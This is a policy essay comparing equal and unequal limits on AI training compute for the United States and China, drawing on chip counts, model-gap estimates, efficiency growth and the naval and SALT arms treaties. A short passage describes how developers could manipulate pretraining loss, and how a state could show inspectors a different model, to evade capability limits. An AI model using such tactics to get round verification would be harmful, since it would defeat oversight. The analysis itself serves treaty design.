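# Equal or Unequal Limits on AI Training Compute for Rival States

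## What would a cap on training compute limit, and what makes it symmetric?

A cap on training compute limits how much calculation developers may use to train an AI model. During training, developers pass huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Several researchers want rival states, above all the United States and China, to agree on such a cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute warns of human extinction if companies build AI far smarter than people before anyone knows how to control it.

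A treaty capping training compute has to set a limit for each state. The cap is symmetric if every state has the same limit and asymmetric if the limits differ. They may differ because the states agree on a ratio, because they freeze holdings that are already unequal, or because one state imposes the limit on the other. Both terms describe the limits, not the outcome. An equal cap permits parity, meaning rough equality between rivals in the thing they limit, but doesn't guarantee it, since a state may stay far below its limit because it has too few chips.

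### Why count calculations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Large training runs use 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates, with much less confidence, that the American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

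A training run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity the developer uses, and the length of the run in seconds. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s at 40% of capacity perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

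People who propose caps worry about capability and use compute as a proxy for it, because models have generally improved as developers used more compute to train them. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats compute as the main determinant of a model's quality and equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. But the relationship is loose. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150, with what Epoch AI guesses was about an eighth of the compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also points out that models would keep improving under a cap lower than what developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms get better.

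A cap would limit compute rather than algorithms mostly because nobody can count algorithms. A new training method can travel in an email or in a researcher's head, and where Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, they have to rely on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers. Chips are easier to count because they are expensive and specialised, a few companies dominate the supply chain, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of individual sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

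Since chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's figures, puts China's share of the AI chips supplied worldwide between 2022 and mid-2026 at 18%, but its share of their computing power at less than 10%. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore affect China quite differently from one that limited computing power.

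### One run, a stock or a year's total

"A cap on compute" can mean at least three things. A per-run ceiling limits the compute used to train any single model. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A treaty could instead limit the compute stock, meaning all the AI chips a state or its companies hold. Or it could limit the total compute a state uses for training in a year, however the state divides that total among models.

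A state's stock of chips is a poor guide to how much training it does, because chips also perform inference, the work of running finished models for users. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. It also judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Training's share appears to be even smaller in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's compute from the work its AI industry does and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which a dedicated training cluster accounts for only 128,000. A limit on stocks would therefore restrict chatbots, video generators and recommendation systems as well as training. A limit on the year's training total would not restrict those other uses, but it would require establishing what every large group of chips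 is doing.

A different weakness of the per-run ceiling is that it leaves unequal chip stocks unchanged. Suppose two states accept the same ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, and one holds a million H100s while the other holds 100,000. On the assumptions above, ten thousand chips finish a run at the ceiling in 29 days, so the first state can have a hundred such runs going at once and the second can have ten. The first state can try ten times as many ideas, keep the best model, and then run ten times as many copies of it, all without breaking the treaty. If Finke is right that progress continues under a ceiling, and some of that progress comes from experiments that need their own chips, the state with more chips will keep gaining an advantage in models.

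The level of a symmetric cap also determines whom it constrains. At the end of 2025, a cap of 2 × 10^25 would have ruled out the American models GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate) and Grok 4, but not two leading Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25) and DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24). The cap of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose would have ruled out all four.

### Stability, and the dispute over equal ceilings

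Much of the argument for equality comes from the concept of strategic stability in nuclear strategy, which has two parts. Crisis stability holds when neither side expects to do better by attacking now than by waiting, even in a tense moment. Arms-race stability holds when neither side expects to gain by building more, or feels forced to build because the other might. Rivals can have one without the other. For example, two states that could each survive an attack and retaliate have little reason to strike first, but they may still spend heavily on new weapons. In a rivalry over AI, the first strike might be sabotage or a cyberattack on a data centre before the other side finishes a decisive model, and the race would be for chips and larger training runs.

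Supporters of equal ceilings argue that a state which signs for less than its rival formally accepts inferiority. They expect it to look for a way out, and in a crisis it may see an attack or a secret programme as its last chance. An equal number is also simple to state and easy to defend at home. Critics reply that an equal limit affects rivals unequally. The leading state gives up far more than the one behind it, and a state with a free press and independent courts finds it harder to hide a data centre than a closed state does. An elected government and a one-party state may also put a very powerful system to different uses. Astral Codex Ten starts from this last concern, that the more important AI becomes, the more it matters that "the free world get it first", but adds that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. Scher and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They list the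 loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their single ceiling, together with some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they think is smaller than on the present course. They accept both because they believe a race to superintelligence is worse.

### Five designs for a leader with 100 and a follower with 10

People mean different things by "equal" limits. Suppose the leader, the state with the most capable AI, has a compute stock of 100 units, and the follower, the state closest behind it, has 10. The table shows the most that each could hold under five possible agreements.

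| Design | Leader | Follower | Change for leader | Change for follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling at 10 | 10 | 10 | −90% | none | 1:1 |
| Equal ceiling at 50 | 50 | up to 50 | −50% | up to five times as much | 1:1 if the follower builds to the limit |
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | none | none | 10:1 |
| Halve both | 50 | 5 | −50% | −50% | 10:1 |
| 2:1 ratio within a total of 60 | 40 | 20 | −60% | twice as much | 2:1 |

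Only the two equal ceilings are symmetric caps, and they affect the two states very differently. A ceiling of 10 requires the leader to dismantle nine tenths of its compute and the follower to do nothing. With a ceiling of 50, the leader gives up half and the follower can grow fivefold, but the leader keeps a 5 to 1 advantage until the follower buys or makes more chips. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that pace a fivefold increase takes about twenty months. If China is any guide, a follower that depended on its own factories might need much longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

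The freeze doesn't require either side to scrap chips, but both lose growth. Another year at 2.6-fold would have added 160 units to the leader's stock and 16 to the follower's. The leader therefore forgoes ten times as much, yet the follower may be the one that objects, because the freeze makes its inferiority permanent. Halving both stocks is fair in percentage terms and leaves their ratio unchanged, but the leader gives up 50 units and the follower 5.

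The ratio deal is the hardest to judge. It limits the leader to 40 units and the follower to 20, while the higher equal ceiling would let the leader keep 50 and the follower reach 50. The leader should prefer the equal ceiling if it mainly wants compute for its own economy and science, and the ratio if it mainly wants to stay ahead, even though the treaty's limits are then described as "unequal" and the leader gives up more chips.

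An equal rule, an equal sacrifice and an equal result are different things, and they conflict when two states start this far apart. If both states end up with x units, the leader gives up 90 more units than the follower, whatever x is. Their percentage sacrifices match only when x = 0, where both give up everything. Unless they agree to a complete ban, negotiators who say they want equality still have to specify whether they mean an equal rule, sacrifice or result.

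### How much compute each side holds

The actual ratio of American to Chinese total AI compute appears to be close to 10 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that it was between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. They recommend that Washington manage its chip sales to hold the ratio at about 8 or 9 to 1, which amounts to an asymmetric cap that one state imposes on another.

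The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. The five American companies would then hold about 14 million and Chinese companies about 1 million, a ratio of 14 to 1.

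The Chinese figure leaves out two large items: chips smuggled in despite American export controls, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would be most of the total. ChinaTalk tried to count rented capacity too. One of its analysts added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds and got about 2.7 million. A colleague, working separately, estimated demand and got the 2.8 million already mentioned. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the second figure rests on a guess that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. The colleague considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to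 5.6 million.

The gap between the United States and China is narrower when measured by where chips end up than by who owns them. Epoch AI's import data, published in October 2026, show that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill, also using Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

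Some of the spread between 7 to 1 and 14 to 1 comes from ignorance. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that American officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Even with a correct count, the chips' computing power would be uncertain, because their rated speed may overstate what they do in practice. But part of the spread depends on definitions, which no intelligence agency can resolve. An American company may own a chip in Malaysia and rent it to a laboratory in Beijing. That chip counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use, and the negotiators of a treaty that limits stocks would have to choose one of these definitions.

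### How far apart the best models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips might suggest. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For most of that period the lag was one year or less, which is at or below the low end of the one to two years that Astral Codex Ten associates with a tenfold advantage in compute.

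Estimates from 2026 vary around the same figure. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. That month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, though a result in one kind of coding is limited evidence for the headline's claim.

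Several of the shorter estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI puts the gap at four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months in September based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills alone.

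By late autumn, published measures conflicted on whether Chinese models were catching up with American ones. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A difference in test scores does not convert into months, and when both models score above 80, there is little room for the difference to grow. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as American rules cut off access to rented chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. Some of the drop on the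 index came from a change in its methods a few weeks earlier.

A fair range for the end of 2026 is four to nine months, with the longer end more likely for the newest releases. Finke assumes about seven months and expects the terms that states would accept to be sensitive to this figure.

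## Does the same compute limit give rivals the same capability?

Two developers who train on the same number of FLOP can produce very different models. One may have better algorithms or data, or may spend more compute before and after the run that the treaty counts. Analysts describe the difference in terms of effective compute, which is the number of FLOP a developer would have needed to get the same result with an older set of methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. A treaty that sets the same FLOP limit for both sides can therefore still leave them with different amounts of effective compute, depending on what each side knows.

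### What a lead in methods is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast methods improve. It combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale, then fitted the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods, including its data. The constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute. The paper estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in a family use the same methods and differ mainly in size.

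Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Under a fixed FLOP ceiling, the best models would still gain about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the 0.55 units a year they gained while compute was growing. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was roughly 0.55 units.

The sixfold figure is rough. Estimates from the three LLaMA families range from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because the families give different values of k. Ho and colleagues got ninefold when they followed the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models.

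Training efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about 2.8-fold (6^(7/12)) in seven months. If the leader's methods are seven months ahead of the follower's and both train at a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the follower would need 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match the leader's model. The leader's advantage is then 0.17 units of capability, about a third of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Seven months is also a common estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, but that gap reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. Seven months of progress in both is worth 0.32 units, or nearly seven times the effective compute. GPT-5 used about 4.4 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If that pair is typical, larger runs explain most of the gap, and better methods explain a factor of only about 1.5. An equal ceiling would remove the advantage from larger runs but leave the advantage from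 better methods, so 2.8 may be too high for the United States and China.

Newer evidence from Anthropic gives methods more weight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by the company's chief science officer, presents its internal measurements. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run.

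*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the 10^26 figure includes the training that follows the main run. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Even so, 10^26 FLOP is within China's reach. At 40% of capacity, the dedicated training cluster in ChinaTalk's estimate would finish such a run in about 23 days.

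### Compute outside the main run

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping America ahead of China, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it wants tighter export controls, but independent researchers have modelled progress in much the same way. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, and infer that slower growth in compute would slow the growth of capabilities.

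AI companies split their compute between training and other uses. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reported in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Only 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and the rest went to training, research, free users and other things. A large final training run also takes chips away from experiments. An Epoch AI analyst said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

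A per-run ceiling doesn't restrict these experiments. Suppose the leader's efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, while the follower's grows fourfold because it has fewer chips to experiment on. The leader's advantage would grow from 2.8-fold to 6.4-fold in two years, even if both sides obeyed the same limit.

Developers also keep training a model after pretraining, the main run that teaches it to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores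 of 130 and 140.5.

Scher and colleagues would limit total training FLOP, which should cover reinforcement learning. But treaty drafters would need to decide which computation counts toward a training run. A developer may use one model to write practice problems for training another, or resume training a model that it finished years ago. If those FLOP don't count, the state with more spare chips effectively gets a higher limit.

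Capability also depends on the compute a model uses to answer. Models that reason at length before answering do much better on hard problems, and a training limit doesn't cover this reasoning because it happens after training. A state with ten times its rival's chips can let the same model reason ten times as long about each question.

### Distillation

Distillation narrows the gap. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the rival's compute and research at little cost. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the final run's FLOP don't include everything that went into them. A treaty that counted only those FLOP would also undercount what went into distilled models.

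Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, gaps in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. It sells the models that Chinese laboratories are said to copy, so its account needs some caution. But distillation does help followers catch up, and so does published research. If together they cut the follower's lag in methods from seven months to three, the leader's advantage at an equal ceiling falls from 2.8 to about 1.6 (6^(3/12)). The table gives the advantage for other lags and rates of progress.

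| Follower's lag in methods | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year | 9-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 9 | 50 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Distillation can even let a developer benefit from more training compute than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP but would let people keep using existing models, even those trained with far more. Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit, and a new model trained within the limit could learn from its answers.

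A follower can copy only the models it can query. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. To preserve its lead under an equal ceiling, a government could encourage companies to hold models back or to block the bulk querying that distillation requires. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington favour stricter export controls and anti-distillation measures so that America can get further ahead and then afford to slow down. Such measures would help America keep its lead under an equal ceiling, and Beijing could reasonably ask for a higher compute limit in return.

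### Limiting capability instead

Limits could instead apply to how capable a model may be, regardless of the compute used to train it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a shared capability ceiling.

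A capability ceiling would equalise the best model that each state is allowed to have. The leader would have to stop at the ceiling, and the follower would eventually reach it. Better methods would save the leader some chips but wouldn't give it a better model. The leader would therefore lose more than under a FLOP ceiling, which would let it keep its advantage in methods. As under a per-run ceiling, the state with more chips could still run more copies of its model.

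A limit on capability is harder to verify than a limit on compute, partly because of timing. Inspectors can estimate a training run's FLOP from the chips used and how long they have been running, so they could stop the run before it crosses the limit. They can test a model's capability only after it has been trained, and by then a state that broke the rule already has the forbidden model. Testing also requires access to the model, which a rival would be reluctant to give.

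In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which developers can measure earlier and which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends common limits based partly on this measure. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. An employee of the evaluator METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

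Loss has serious problems as a shared limit for rivals. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, although the two models are close in capability. The companies test on different text, and OpenAI uses its own private code. Two governments would need a common test text that neither side's models had trained on, and they would have to agree on how much of it should be in Chinese.

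Loss also does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A limit set between the two losses would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also manipulate loss with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate declines near the end of training and adding a second training objective. Either can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. Kaplan prefers to add broad capability tests, on which a company can look weak only by making its product worse or by lying. That reasoning fits companies better than states, because a government with a secret military model has no customers to lose and could hand inspectors a different model.

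Broad tests would cause disputes even among honest parties. Ho and colleagues note that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the compute it may use to answer. If someone splits one test into two similar halves, their method gives that test twice the weight. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on one coding test, and Google's Gemini models do better on a test of locating images, so Anthropic would reach a limit based on a coding-heavy index sooner than Google would. The index also would not quickly expose a secret acceleration. In simulations, their method needed two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, and when the pace had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average.

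### Whether a FLOP ceiling has to fall

If efficiency grows g-fold a year, a ceiling that starts at F₀ has to fall to F₀/g^t after t years to hold capability constant. At sixfold growth, it has to halve about every five months. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would drop to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and to 2.8 × 10^22 after two. A ceiling that stayed at 10^24 would, after about 31 months, allow models as capable as those that need 10^26 FLOP today.

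The same hundredfold gain would undermine monitoring. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Sixteen H100s could finish a run of that size in about 18 days. After 31 months, such a run would achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP now. Their restrictions on research are meant to slow such gains, and their draft also allows the thresholds to be changed.

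The fall might not need to be so steep. Some methods help large models more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, has a greater advantage over its predecessor at larger scales. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, so their sixfold figure may be too high for small runs. Restrictions on research, or on the chips that experiments use, would slow progress further.

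Finke expects the ceiling to rise in steps as states meet agreed conditions. But even a constant ceiling loosens gradually in effect, because capability would still grow by about 0.3 units a year on the central estimate. Raising the ceiling tenfold would add nearly 0.4 units at once, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace. States that wanted to pause capability growth would have to lower the ceiling first.

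How quickly methods spread mostly determines which side a falling ceiling favours. If the follower stays seven months behind, neither side's new models improve, and the leader keeps its 2.8-fold advantage. If the follower's methods improve more slowly than the ceiling falls, its new models get worse. If methods spread quickly, the follower catches up, and large training clusters lose much of their value. The leader seems better placed overall, because it would also keep the large models it trained before the treaty, and a follower without equally good models would find it hard to train them without distillation.

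The two governments would also have to agree on how fast the limit should fall, and much of the best evidence would be inside the leader's laboratories. The leader would have a reason to understate its gains, because admitting them would lower its own limit. A fixed schedule avoids that problem but requires guessing g. Over two years, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 36 if growth is sixfold a year, and by a factor of 2,500 if it is fiftyfold.

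## How did earlier arms treaties set equal and unequal ceilings?

Governments have chosen between equal and unequal limits before, on battleships, missiles and tanks. Some treaties gave rivals the same limit, some set a ratio, and some froze whatever each side already had.

### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War the United States and Japan kept building large fleets, and Britain had to try to keep up. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three powers build no capital ships (the largest warships, mainly battleships) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix their tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The 1922 treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to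 the reference publisher EBSCO.

Britain gave up a naval lead when it accepted equality with the United States at the Washington Conference. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article by the historian Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, reports a Japanese estimate that put existing British, American and Japanese strength at 147, 100 and 70.5. But many of the British ships were becoming obsolete, and Britain expected to come third in an open race, so equality was the better outcome. The treaty also set no cap on cruisers, which Britain relied on to protect its sea routes.

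Japan had to accept 60% of American tonnage. Its navy had wanted 70%, because naval planners thought a fleet that crossed an ocean to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, a little too small to attack with confidence. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times the size. American planners insisted on 60% because they had made much the same calculation. The gap between the two limits was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

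Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, was an admiral and the navy minister. He overruled his own officers and accepted, citing Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. An open race would probably have left Japan with much less than 60%, since the American economy was several times larger. Kato also got Article XIX in return, in which the three powers agreed not to strengthen their bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, where it expected to fight. Hughes thought he was giving up little, because he doubted that Congress would ever pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines.

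The navies soon began a new race in cruisers. At Geneva in 1927, the United States and Britain both wanted parity but failed to agree, because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. A conference in London settled the matter in 1930. Japan got about 70% of American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers.

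These terms were better for Japan than those of 1922, yet the reaction there was far worse. Naval officers accused the government of overriding the military command, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In 1931 the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley published a book revealing that his office had read Tokyo's cables during the Washington conference, so Hughes had known that Kato could go down to 60%. The book sold widely in Japan.

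By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", meaning an equal ceiling on fleets. The United States and Britain refused because they had to defend more than one ocean, so equal fleets would have made Japan the strongest power in its own region. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

The ratio gave the treaty's opponents an effective slogan, but it is hard to know how much it contributed to Japan's withdrawal. Japan had lived with the ratio for over a decade. In that time the Depression had begun, the Japanese army had seized Manchuria and Japan had left the League of Nations. A government that meant to expand in China had reasons to want a bigger fleet whatever the ratio. The opponents also misjudged what would happen without the ratio, which had probably restrained the United States more than Japan. In 1940 Congress approved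 an expansion of the American navy by about 70%, which Japan could not come close to matching.

Equal ceilings also caused resentment. The treaty gave France and Italy the same tonnage, which France disliked because it had two coastlines and a much larger empire to defend. In 1930 France refused to accept parity in smaller ships, and neither country joined the new limits on cruisers.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank that opposes any signed limit on AI, argues that the other navies had spent years planning around the limits when Japan abandoned them. That is partly right, but Japan's notice ended the treaty for everyone, and the United States and Britain had the same two years to prepare. They chose to sign a new treaty in 1936 that limited the size and guns of battleships, with an escape clause they used in 1938.

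### Missiles: from an unequal freeze to equal totals

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits on missile defences, at first two sites and 200 interceptors in total for each country. The Interim Agreement, commonly called SALT I, froze launchers for long-range missiles at unequal numbers for five years.

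The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the United States could keep 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. At sea, the United States could go from 656 launch tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. Each new tube had to replace an older launcher, so the overall totals were 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, 38% more.

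The Nixon administration accepted the smaller number because the Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly and the United States had no plans to add any, so a freeze would stop only the Soviet buildup. The freeze also left out bombers and multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), in which the United States was ahead. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. In 1972 the Soviet Union had not yet deployed MIRVs, and the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads. SALT I also did not count British and French submarines, or the American aircraft on carriers and at European bases that could reach Soviet territory.

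Counting launchers was a little like counting AI chips without asking how powerful they are, and it overstated what Soviet forces could do.

But the public could see the launcher totals, and Senator Henry Jackson objected to them. He argued that the American lead in warheads was temporary, because Soviet missiles were bigger and could each carry more warheads once the Soviet Union developed MIRVs. His amendment to the resolution approving SALT I asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to below Soviet levels. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a magazine article on the agreements, reports that the administration supported the amendment. Congress also committed itself to a vigorous programme of weapons research. Jackson was right that the Soviet Union would develop MIRVs, and by November 1978 it had 704 launchers for missiles equipped with them.

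At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to the same total of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. To reach this agreement, the Soviet Union stopped asking for extra missiles to offset the allied submarines and the American aircraft near its borders, and the United States accepted that the Soviet Union would keep 308 very large missiles with no American equivalent.

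SALT II, signed in 1979, kept the equal totals and lowered the overall limit to 2,250, starting in 1981. The treaty came with an agreed count of each side's forces, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The table adds up the main categories.

| Forces in November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 |
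| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 704 |

The Soviet Union had 37% more missile launchers than the United States. Counting bombers as well, including some American ones in storage, reduced the Soviet lead to 10%. The United States led by almost half in missiles with MIRVs. To meet the limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 34.

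*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a history of the negotiations, records that equal numbers were a principal American objective from the start of the SALT II talks. Yet Jackson opposed the result too, partly because of the 308 large missiles. The two sides also disagreed about what equality meant. The preamble, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, refers to "the principle of equality and equal security". Soviet negotiators took equal security to mean allowing for every enemy the Soviet Union faced, including Britain, France and China, while most American senators took equality to mean equal numbers.

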